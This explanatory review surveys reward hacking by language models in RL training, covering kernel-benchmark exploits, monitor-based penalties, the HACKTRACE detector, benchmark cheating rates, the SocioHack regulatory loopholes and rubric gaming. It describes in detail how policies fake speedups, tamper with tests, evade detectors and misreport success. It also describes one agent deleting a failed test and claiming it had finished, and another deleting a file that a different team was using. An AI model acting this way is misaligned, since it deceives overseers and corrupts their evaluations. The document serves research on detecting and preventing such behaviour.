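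Switching to a stronger model helped, but on tasks with several operations the new model rewrote only the easy ones and left the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) calls similar behaviour "lazy" optimisation. Baronio and colleagues responded to the problem by giving zero reward to code that contains a PyTorch functional operator or any of the Python keywords "try", "except" or "pass".

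These rules check for visible signs of an exploit instead of its cause. Legitimate code can also contain "try" or "pass", but flagging it does little harm because the policy can learn to avoid those words. A bigger concern is that the policy could use substitutes the rules miss. The appendix describes a search for two parts of PyTorch, torch.nn and torch.nn.functional. If the check covers only those names, a policy could still call PyTorch's matrix multiplication through torch.matmul, which belongs to neither.

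Tehrani and colleagues identified six exploits while training GPT-5 to write kernels:

- calling the standard PyTorch operation directly
- passing its result through a kernel that only copies it
- adding a kernel that changes nothing, for example by adding zero
- running a kernel and ignoring its output
- putting the kernel in a branch of the code that never runs
- defining a kernel and never calling it

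All six only pretend to use a custom kernel, and none of them interferes with the clock. CUDA-L1's four exploits are the reverse, since they all fake speed. The rewards may explain the difference. For a correct kernel, Tehrani and colleagues used

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)),

where the speedup is relative to PyTorch's optimising compiler. Matching the compiler already earns 0.55, and no speedup can earn more than 1. The policy therefore had less to gain from faking a speedup of 18 than CUDA-L1's policy did. It is also possible that each team mainly found the kinds of exploit it was looking for.

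To stop these exploits, a program traces the code from its starting point and gives a reward of zero if it finds no reference to a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that the code never calls, but not one in a branch that never runs, because its name still appears. GPT-5 then judges the remaining code with a prompt that lists the known exploits and, sensibly, offers an "unknown" label for new ones. However, the policy that wrote the code also started as GPT-5, and the studies of shared errors described earlier suggest that the two may overlook the same things.

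### Checking against the limits of the hardware

*SOL-ExecBench*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed record of kernel exploits. Working at the chip company NVIDIA, they ran AI agents on 235 tasks and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. Four exploits accounted for 560 of these.

| Exploit | How it works | Main defence | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
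| Lower precision | Calculates with fewer digits, then converts the result | Tighter limits on numerical error | 6.4% |
| Altered clock | Replaces the functions that measure time | Check that key functions have not moved in memory | 3.3% |
| Hidden streams | Does work that the timer does not cover | Ban on extra streams | 2.5% |
| Stored results | Returns an answer saved during the correctness check | New copies of inputs, shifting memory addresses, a language-model judge | 1.6% |

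The most common exploit, using fewer bits per value, is also among the hardest to spot from a jump in reward. Halving the bits per value halves the data a kernel has to move, so when memory traffic limits its speed, the kernel runs at most about twice as fast. That speedup is probably too small to trigger CUDA-L1's checking model.

Some agents put precompiled machine code into their submissions, disguised as text, and loaded it when the program ran. Reading the source code doesn't reveal what such a program does, even to a judge with expert knowledge of kernels. Some patches also block legitimate work. For example, banning extra streams stops one exploit but prevents some legitimate optimisations.

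SOL-ExecBench has another safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising an exploit. For each task, a program estimates the shortest time the hardware would need, by taking the larger of

- the number of arithmetic operations divided by the GPU's maximum operations per second, and
- the amount of data to move divided by the maximum data rate.

Lin and colleagues treat any kernel that appears to beat this limit as a reason to investigate. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also recommends comparing results with hardware limits. It recommends inspecting high-scoring kernels too, because new exploits keep appearing after each patch and are often harder to detect.

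The hardware limit works as an independent check, but only against extreme exploits. Suppose the limit is 1 millisecond. A kernel that takes 6 milliseconds and hides half its work from the timer appears to take 3, which is false but still above the limit, so the check misses it. The check can also raise false alarms, because the limit is estimated from the sizes of the inputs and not their values. For example, the CUDA-L1 kernel that returned zeros might beat the limit even though its output was correct.

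Held-out tests can reveal less extreme exploits. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* scored kernel-writing agents on tasks they could not access while improving their code.

### Who recognised the exploits and who wrote the patches

| System | Who recognised the exploits | Who wrote the patches |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | The researchers, a checking model and GitHub users | The researchers |
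| AI CUDA Engineer | Outside users first, then the researchers | The researchers |
| Kevin | The researchers | The researchers |
| GPT-5 kernel training | The researchers, with GPT-5 judging new code | The researchers |
| SOL-ExecBench | The researchers, with automatic checks and a language-model judge | The researchers |

None of these systems used a language model to write the changes to the verifier. The remaining exploits are ones that both the researchers and their tools missed, so they are weak evidence about what a language model can recognise on its own. Lazy evaluation and the memory flaw still show that a team can overlook an exploit that outsiders then find quickly, although the outsiders had the advantage of being able to concentrate on the published kernels with the most surprising results.

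KernelGuard, a system for live kernel-writing competitions, leaves more of the patching to a model. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* explains that experts wrote the first rules and a language-model judge looks for further exploits. The judge's most confident findings become fixed rules that take little compute to run and that people can inspect. These rules go further than CUDA-L1's database because they apply to every submission, while CUDA-L1 consults its database only after a jump in reward. Hacker-fixer loops, covered later, automate the repair of KernelBench's verifier more fully.

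After the organisers introduced KernelGuard, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% of 141,800 to 0.37% of 40,998. This is encouraging evidence from real competitors, but there was no comparison group, and competitors may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. The count also includes only recognised hacks, so part of the fall could come from competitors switching to exploits that neither the rules nor the judge detected.

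## Code training with hack detectors: what happens to undetected hacks

CUDA-L1's checking model examined only suspicious jumps in reward. Other researchers run a detector on every answer during training and patch the exploits by subtracting points whenever it flags a hack. If they also know which answers are hacks, they can count the ones the detector misses and see how training affects them. Kinds of hack that the detector consistently misses tend to spread, while random misses do less damage.

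### A testbed with one known loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on 992 LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will evaluate the solution. This creates a loophole, because a solution can define its own function with that name, which replaces the real one. Some policies wrote a version that returned without checking anything, while others wrote one that checked only the easy examples from the problem statement.

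An answer earns 0.5 points if its code compiles and 3 more if it passes whichever version of run_tests is in force. As an independent score, the researchers also run the original tests separately, where the policy can't replace them. They count an answer as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the original ones, and as an honest success if it passes the original tests and leaves run_tests alone.

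The prompt doesn't suggest cheating, and the untrained model almost never cheats. But all ten training runs without a detector ended in reward hacking, which Wong and colleagues define as producing more hacks than correct answers.

### The first benchmark, in 2025

In 2025, the same researchers tried several interventions on an earlier version of the testbed, with three training runs per setting. Without an intervention, the trained policies hacked on about 79% of test problems.

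One intervention penalized flagged answers by cancelling the 3 points for passing, and the other filtered them out of the training update. With perfect flags taken from the original tests, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and filtering kept it at 0.9%.

Imperfect detectors gave less predictable results. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. It was trained on examples of this particular hack and was right about 80% of the time during training, but no run with the probe penalty ended in hacking. A simulated detector that was right 90% of the time and made random errors did worse, with one of its three runs ending in hacking. A language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was right only about half the time during training. Penalties based on its flags still gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used its flags to filter data ended in hacking.

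A weakness of filtering is that the policy still learns from the hacks the detector missed, and all of these earned the full 3.5 points. A penalty keeps the flagged hacks in the training data, where their low rewards discourage hacking in general.

The benchmark also included a method without a detector, in which the training prompt asks for hacks and the test prompt does not. This is meant to make the policy link hacking to the request. The method gave modest protection, and the results varied widely between runs.

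### When hacking pays despite the penalty

The 2026 experiments used ten runs per setting and more realistic detectors. The probe was trained on examples of deception and flattery unrelated to the testbed. The main judge, Qwen3 235B, received a description of the evaluation and a general list of hacking behaviours, but no mention of the loophole.

The rewards allow a rough estimate of how good a detector has to be. Let m be the share of hacks it misses, f the share of honest answers it wrongly flags, and s the share of problems the policy can solve honestly. With a 3-point penalty, and assuming that hacks always pass their own tests, the average rewards are

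hacking: 0.5 + 3m

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

Hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt when the detector's miss rate is greater than the policy's solve rate minus the detector's false-positive rate. Policies were solving about 35% of problems when hacking rose sharply. At that solve rate, if the detector is wrong at random 10% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns 1.25.

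The table applies this rule to the detectors' error rates before training. Its last column is s − f, the highest miss rate at which honest attempts still earn more reward on average than hacks.

| Detector | Hacks caught | False alarms | Hacks missed | Highest tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% | 33% | 32% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% | 33% | 31% |
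| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% | 16% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% | 13% | 30% |

The probe is far from good enough, and the Qwen3 235B judge is borderline. Most training runs with either detector still ended in hacking. Policies trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

A detector's hit rate on old examples is a poor guide to how it will do in training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had almost the same error rates before training, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1 lost less accuracy as the policy changed.

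### Whether missed hacks grow

Suppose half of a policy's hacks are type A, which the detector always flags, and half are type B, which it never flags. Type A earns 0.5 points and type B earns 3.5, so training favours B. The share of hacks caught falls from 50% to almost zero, although the detector itself has not changed. If the detector instead flags each hack with 50% probability, both types earn 2 points on average and training favours neither.

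The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues flipped some of the true labels to simulate a detector with random errors, which give the policy no pattern to learn. At 70% accuracy, the simulated detector did at least as well as the real probe and judge, which had been 76% and 86% accurate before training.

Real detectors make systematic errors, and the hacks they missed became more common. In the probe runs, hacking first spread through answers that the probe had misjudged from the start. Some policies learned to write hacks that detectors were less likely to flag. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges not used in those runs lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same answers, so the overlap in models' errors matters here too.

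The share of hacks that the judge missed grew overall, but not every kind of hack that was hard for the judge became more common. Wong and colleagues found seven reasonably common features of answers that had a statistically significant link to the judge missing a hack. Five of them were more common in runs with the judge than in runs without a detector, and one rose from 5% to 29% of hacks, but all five were only very weakly linked to misses. The two features with the strongest links were less common in runs with the judge, with one falling from 90% to 64%.

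Hacks that a detector misses don't always become dominant. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs, and penalties based on it suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. The problems in that experiment were somewhat easier, which also reduces hacking. Without any detector, hacking appeared in only 60% of runs on the easiest set of problems, and it started about 70 steps later than on the hard set. A policy that often solves problems honestly gets more reward for doing so before it discovers the loophole.

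Some hacks also persist even when the detector catches them. When Wong and colleagues halved the penalty, policies learned the hack without having to evade detection, because the penalty was too small and infrequent to prevent it. When the penalty was instead twice the reward for passing and rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers.

### Better detectors on two other tasks

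Wong and colleagues then tested improved designs on two tasks where hacks look more like ordinary answers. In the first, a patient asks a medical question and suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The reward gives 1 point for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong guess. In the second, the policy writes short biographies, and the reward counts detail double, which encourages the policy to invent facts.

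The detectors started out weak. Qwen3 235B caught 14% of the medical hacks and 29% of the invented biographies. The biography probe had caught 68% of the hacks in earlier examples, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged in training.

The researchers lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, replaced some hard problems with easier ones and used a stronger judge. When the detector was a probe, they removed flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. On the medical task, these changes cut the hacking rate by about 23 percentage points compared with no detector, matching the rate of policies trained without the loophole. The improved probe wrongly flagged 48% of honest answers, up from 10%, but performance fell by only about 1 point. Many false alarms may be acceptable in exchange for catching more hacks when flagged answers are only removed from training.

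On the biographies, the first version of the judge did not reduce hacking, while the improved version cut it by 86 points, almost eliminating it. The improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. Even with the best judge, Wikipedia supported 32% of the claims in the biographies, compared with 49% when the reward had no loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped reward hacking without reducing performance.

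### A detector that kept working

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the central claim. Its detector reads the internal states that a coding model computes while writing its answer, and the most accurate version also checks simple features of the finished code. On problems it had not seen, that version caught 99% of hacks and wrongly flagged 1% of other answers.

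Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B using a version of the detector that reads only the internal states. The prompt openly allowed shortcuts, such as printing the expected outputs. A solution earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus λψ, where ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1 and λ is the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight λ | Hacks as a share of passing solutions |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% |
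| 0.5 | 81% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 2–3% |
| 10 | 1–5% |

When the weight λ is 0.5, a hack that the detector recognises with full confidence still earns 0.5 points, while an honest failure earns nothing. That result has little to do with hacks the detector misses. At higher values of λ, hacking nearly disappeared, and the share of attempts that were honest and passed hidden tests rose from 3–6% to 16–19%.

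Cheating did not come back as training went on, as it should have if the few missed hacks had been multiplying. With λ at 10, hacks made up 0.8% of passing solutions late in training, between steps 260 and 360. A larger policy, Qwen3-14B, showed no cheating at step 120. Penalising the hacks the detector caught seems to have discouraged the ones it missed, much as a good patch can close exploits that nobody saw. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or a stronger policy could still change this.

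When training used a cruder detector that judges code by its word frequencies, the hacks it missed spread. By step 240, it gave 339 of 344 hacks a score below 0.5, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. The detector based on internal states, which played no part in that training, flagged 96% of the same hacks. This supports the earlier idea of giving a second reviewer different material from the first.

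### What makes a hack hard to spot

Language models recognise blatant hacks well. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents problems on which they could easily cheat by hard-coding answers or editing the test files. It compared three detection methods against human review: a language model judge, held-out tests and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little.

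Held-out tests can miss hacks too. Jiang and colleagues found 150 solutions that contained special branches for the visible test inputs but still passed the hidden tests. A judge reading the code could object to these solutions.

Detection also depends on the kind of hack. Jiang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to judge code it had written, and measured how often it gave a hack a higher detection score than an honest solution to the same problem, where 50% is chance. It did so 99.5% of the time when the tests were read-only and hacks had to be in the solution itself, but only 67% of the time when the policy could also edit the tests. This looks like a weakness in one model's ability to detect its own hacks, although a better prompt might have reduced it.

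A judge with more evidence did much better. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original and final tests, a comparison of the two, the finished code and the results of running it. They based the dataset on its labels, and a human auditor working with a language model agreed with the final labels on 97% of a sample. GPT-5.4 is also a far stronger model than Qwen3-8B, so the extra evidence can't explain all of the improvement.

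Detectors also have trouble with hacks unlike the ones they were trained on. When Jiang and colleagues left one family of hacks out of the detector's training, it still separated hacks inside the solution from other code 99% of the time, but for tampering with tests the figure was only 76% to 82%. Detectors trained only on successful hacks also often ranked failed attempts to edit the tests below honest code, although training should discourage those attempts too.

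Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to detect hacks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026, and all five cheated. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted the behaviour and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI also found that reading the models' written reasoning was not enough to detect cheating, according to *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026).

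### Rolling back training at Anthropic

A developer that notices a hack late can penalize it or discard the affected training. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

A patched reward no longer rewards the exploit, but the policy has already learned it and has to unlearn it through further training. Rolling back to an earlier copy of the policy removes the habit along with anything else the policy picked up from it. This matters because, in research cited by Wong and colleagues, models that learned to hack their rewards also became misaligned in other ways.

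But a rollback, like a patch, depends on someone noticing the hack, since an unnoticed hack would have given no reason to go back. And if Anthropic had restarted from the earlier copy without also fixing the training tasks, the policy could have found the same exploit again.

### How often current models cheat

According to news reports in December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat during ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In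 one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in December 2026.

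The test compares 20 models and doesn't track cheating over time. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a new model can still cheat often, as Gemini 4 Hydrogen did. The rates also include only cheating that Gray Swan's scoring detects. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't simply train on them. Even so, if developers have trained away the kinds of cheating that are easiest to detect, a low score is weaker evidence about the other kinds.

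Other tests give very different rates because they use different tasks and count different things. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity challenges, audited every record, and found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes. Earlier audits of other runs on the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of records and 3.4% of successful ones. Different models and settings may explain part of that gap, but closer auditing probably explains some too.

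Kouremetis also tried to stop the cheating with instructions. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more with an instruction than without one.

Rates in everyday use appear to be lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent that was converting a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Its final message did not mention the deletion.

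## Simulated regulations and grading rubrics: patching rules written in plain language

When a policy writes code, hidden tests can often show whether an answer is a hack. Many tasks have no such tests, and their rules are written in plain language, like a regulation or a marking scheme. A language model can patch these rules by adding a sentence, but the policy can then look for another plan with the same effect that the sentence doesn't cover. In SocioHack, a set of simulated regulations, the patch writer started from exploits that had already succeeded, and many of its patches closed them only partly. Loops that revise grading rubrics depend more on the writer noticing what is wrong with an answer that scores well.

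### How SocioHack works

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) simulated 72 rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with known loopholes, removed the amendments that later closed them, and kept those amendments as an answer key. These regulations cover subjects including airline tickets, insider trading and drug patents. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 have those planted loopholes in invented worlds.

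The policy is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It reads the regulation, the patches so far and a list of what earns or loses points. In the airline environment, for example, every dollar saved on the fare earns 1 point and arriving at the destination earns 50. The policy then writes a plan in ordinary prose. It is asked to get a high score, and its instructions don't mention loopholes.

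Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, simulates the plan's outcome. It matches the plan to actions on a fixed list, works out their consequences from a set of rules, and adds up the points. The policy is never shown the list or the rules.

The policy writes six plans per round. A plan that violates a patch or ignores the required format earns no reward. Any other plan earns 1 point if its score beats the best so far and 0.5 if it doesn't, plus up to 1 point for its rank among the round's acceptable plans. The top plan in a round can therefore earn 2 points if it sets a record, but at most 1.5 otherwise. This favours plans that beat the record, so the search continues after each patch. Because of the points for rank, the best plan still available earns a good reward even when its score is far below the record.

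After each round, Gemini 3 Flash writes a rule against each loophole that succeeded, and the system adds the rule to the policy's next prompt. Gemini receives the plan that just worked and an instruction to close the loophole, whereas the model in Eureka had to find the exploit in a page of statistics.

In standard runs of ten rounds, the trained policy's plans matched 61% of the historical amendments in the answer key. The same model, given the same growing list of patches but no training, matched 43%. In the invented worlds, the trained policy found 52% of the planted loopholes, fewer than the 61% found by sampling 60 plans from the untrained model. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to the many interacting weaknesses in real regulations, which leave more to find after the first patch.

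### Patches to the wording and patches to the mechanism

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical environments.

| Environment | Step with the highest score | Loopholes found | Patches written | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 50 | 46 | 42 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 0 | 65 | 54 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 36 | 12 | 12 | 0% |
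| Drug patents | 12 | 64 | 58 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 1 | 32 | 32 | 0% |

Scores mostly levelled off early, but new loopholes kept accumulating through all 100 rounds. Many of the later plans scored poorly and still used the same underlying exploit, reworded to fit the patches better. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches restricted the visible terms in which an exploit earned points without changing its mechanism.

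The drug-patent environment is based on the US Hatch-Waxman Act, which governs when cheaper generic copies of a drug can reach the market. If the maker of the original drug sues a generic manufacturer over a patent, approval of the generic can pause for 30 months. The exploits in this environment are ways to keep generics off the market for longer.

The first patch allowed only one such pause for each generic application. The next patches limited delays caused by legal settlements and the size of "reverse payments", in which the original maker pays a rival to stay out. But a company that may no longer pay its rival in cash could offer it an overpriced supply contract instead. This would comply with a patch that mentions only payments, and the generic would arrive just as late. A patch aimed at the mechanism would count the months of delay, whatever caused them.

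The writer's patches sometimes came closer to addressing the mechanism. Later patches in the same run capped the total period of protection across all reformulations of a drug, which closes several routes at once. They also limited the number of lawsuits per drug and restricted "product hopping", which means moving patients to a slightly altered version that has new patents.

People have patched these rules in much the same way. Congress limited the pauses in 2003, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that reverse payments could be challenged under antitrust law. Bills against product hopping and excessive patent lawsuits had still not passed in 2026. The patches in the simulation appeared in roughly this order, which suggests that closing one route at a time is not unique to language models. The models may also have been drawing on what they had read about the real reforms.

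Recognizing exploits was not the main obstacle, because the loop had already identified each successful plan as a loophole. Even a patch writer that recognized every exploit could have written patches that were too narrow. An exploit that survives such a loop may closely resemble one the writer has seen several times.

The table shows that in the last round, no plan passed in four of the environments, and about one in six passed in the fifth. The accumulated patches may have become hard to get around, even if each one was narrow. They may also have become so restrictive that honest plans failed too. Liu and colleagues don't report whether an honest plan would have passed with 58 patches in place, and a single round of six plans is a small sample.

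### Self-critique and larger penalties

Liu and colleagues also asked the policy model to criticise the strategies it had found. On average it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative, and the share varied widely between subjects. It reliably flagged strategies that raised an explicit legal or ethical issue, but systematically missed those that relied on ambiguous procedures or on interactions between several institutions' rules. As with the security flaws in code described earlier, these misses suggest blind spots more than chance.

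The 37% figure, however, measures a different model from the one that wrote the patches. It also comes without a false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how often the model would flag an honest strategy. Some of the strategies also mix loopholes with normal advice. One airline plan recommended "hidden-city" tickets, where the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection, but it also recommended booking seven to sixteen weeks ahead, which no airline would object to. A model that does not label such a plan exploitative may be applying a stricter definition than the researchers'.

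Larger penalties did little to prevent loopholes. Liu and colleagues multiplied every negative item in the scoring list by a factor between 0 and 20. In a social-media environment, an account suspension normally deducts 100 points, so at the highest setting it deducts 2,000. The policy took longer to find its first loophole, but the share of historical amendments it rediscovered stayed about the same.

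The airline plan suggests why. Under it, travellers would bring only carry-on luggage so they could leave early, and keep their frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings so the airline would have nothing to suspend. Raising a penalty does not deter a plan that never triggers it. The penalties in HACKTRACE, described in the previous section, worked much better because a detector applied them to the hack itself and not to its possible consequences.

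Changes to the training method also had limited effects. In three environments, making the policy's writing much less random cut the average share of rediscovered amendments from 70% to 57%, mostly because the policy explored less. Other standard restraints changed the share by only a few percentage points.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

In SocioHack, Gemini 3 Flash simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches and judged afterwards whether a plan matched a historical amendment. People checked 100 of these judgements, and the model agreed with their final labels on 93. That is good agreement, especially since the two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83 before a third person settled the differences.

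In one of the seven errors, the judge found no match between a drug company's plan to buy delays through settlements and the historical amendment that banned reverse payments, although both concern the same scheme. This is only one case, but if the model made the same mistake when it wrote or applied a patch, a reworded plan could get past a rule meant to stop it.

A policy might also learn to exploit the simulator instead of the regulation. Human annotators accepted the simulator's reading of a plan's actions in 90% of their labels. Liu and colleagues also showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 54% of the time, close to chance, so they conclude that it was not simply exploiting the simulator's preferences. This result is weak evidence, because training can reinforce a habit that earns reward even if the model can't predict the reward when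 asked.

The answer key is also limited because it contains only loopholes that regulators noticed and closed. About 13% of the distinct plans for the historical environments matched no amendment, and some of these may be new loopholes while others may be unworkable. Liu and colleagues repeated the short runs with four other open models, which rediscovered 46% to 52% of the amendments, but the evidence about long-term patching comes from only five runs with one policy model.

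### Rubrics as rewards

Developers already use rubrics to train language models. Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, and a judge model decides which ones an answer meets. In the simplest version, the reward is

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight.

Rubrics make it possible to train on questions without a single correct answer, such as requests for medical advice, but they also leave things out. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

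A policy can exploit a rubric by persuading the judge that it has met a criterion when it hasn't, which calls for a better judge or clearer wording. It can also actually meet the criteria while the answer as a whole gets worse, and that calls for new criteria.

The main systems for revising rubrics differ in who looks for these problems and what they look at.

| System | Who spots the problem | Who writes the criterion | What the writer compares or inspects |
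|---|---|---|---|
| Rubicon | The researchers | The researchers | Answers with unusually high rewards in early training |
| Refinement-through-Differentiation | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | The two best answers from other, stronger models |
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | o3-mini | Answers from the current policy and an earlier one |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | All the policy's current answers to a question |

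### Rubicon: a rule against praise

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Rubicon with more than 10,000 rubrics from people and language models. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria. The researchers collected answers with abnormally high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into categories, and wrote a "defence rubric" for the later stages of training.

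The published version gives a score of zero to any answer that opens with praise for the user's question or includes praise for the answer itself, however good the rest is. An example of the second is a closing note that the answer is well structured and comprehensive, which a judge can mistake for evidence of quality.

This patch also mostly targets wording. The judge's instructions are to check the first sentence for praise of the question, so a policy could open with something neutral and move the compliment to the second. The test for self-praise looks for certain sentence patterns, notes and bold labels. The exploit works because the judge gives credit for an answer's claims about itself, and the defence rubric doesn't change that. Huang and colleagues don't report how often either habit, or a variant of it, occurred afterwards, so it is unclear whether the policy ever found a way around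 the rule.

They do report that the patch ended the sudden jumps in reward that had spoiled earlier runs, and that this let them train for longer. Across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, Rubicon averaged 70.5, compared with 65.3 for the model it started from. This gain comes from the whole training method, and no comparison isolates the effect of the defence rubric. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later compared Rubicon with a policy trained from the same starting model on a mixture of rubrics, overall ratings and code-based checks. The mixed reward improved every benchmark in that comparison, and the paper concludes that robust gains depend on how developers build the reward.

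One of Rubicon's published answers shows a behaviour the defence rubric would not catch. A user asks when in its life the model has felt most alive. The original model explains that it has no such experiences, while Rubicon describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as if it had taken one. Huang and colleagues present this as an example of the more human style their rubrics rewarded. Some users might want a story, but others would consider it a false answer to a sincere question.

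### Writing criteria from the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, revise the rubric before training starts. Their argument is that mistakes among the highest-scoring answers do the most damage. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the probability of an answer ends up proportional to

(its original probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1 and all answers start out equally likely. If a mediocre answer wrongly gets 1.0 and an excellent one gets 0.9, the mediocre answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the excellent one. A similar mix-up between answers at 0.1 and 0.2 hardly matters, because both become thousands of times less likely than the one at 1.0.

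The Refinement-through-Differentiation method therefore focuses on the highest-scoring answers. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric for each question, and the system uses it to score a pool of answers from strong models. GPT-4.1 then compares the best two answers and adds criteria that tell them apart. The system uses the new rubric to select the next pair.

With the first rubrics, the trained policy beat a comparison model on 21.7% of health questions. With rubrics revised four times using varied, high-quality answers, it won on 34.4%. Its win rate on finance questions rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. Zhang and colleagues report that the revised rubrics also reduced reward hacking.

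GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these contests, so a flaw it can't recognise would affect neither the rubrics nor the verdicts. The researchers used one model for both to keep differences between two models' tastes out of the comparison. A separate benchmark with criteria from physicians gives more independent support: the score rose from 0.30 to 0.35.

The writer in this method never sees the policy being trained. It can learn what separates a great answer from a good one, but it can't notice a trick that the policy develops during training and that strong models don't use.

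### Writing criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues built OnlineRubrics, which adds grading criteria as the policy changes. At each step, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the human-written rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria. The researchers prompt it to focus on criteria that separate truly helpful answers from those "gaming the system". Some of the resulting criteria address gaming, such as one against listing too many details.

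Rezaei and colleagues give a simple mathematical reason to expect this to help. They assume that the true reward is a weighted list of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. The error in each training update is then at most

G × W,

where W is the total weight of the missing criteria and G depends on the policy. If criteria worth 10 points are missing and the writer adds one worth 4, W falls to 6. A criterion that the writer never thinks of stays in W for good. The researchers accordingly describe their method as a step toward the true criteria and not a full recovery of them.

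AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model. The results show a gain, but also suggest that an exploit probably remains. The last column corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics and a fixed general list | 44.4% | 30.3% |
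| New criteria, compared with the initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| New criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

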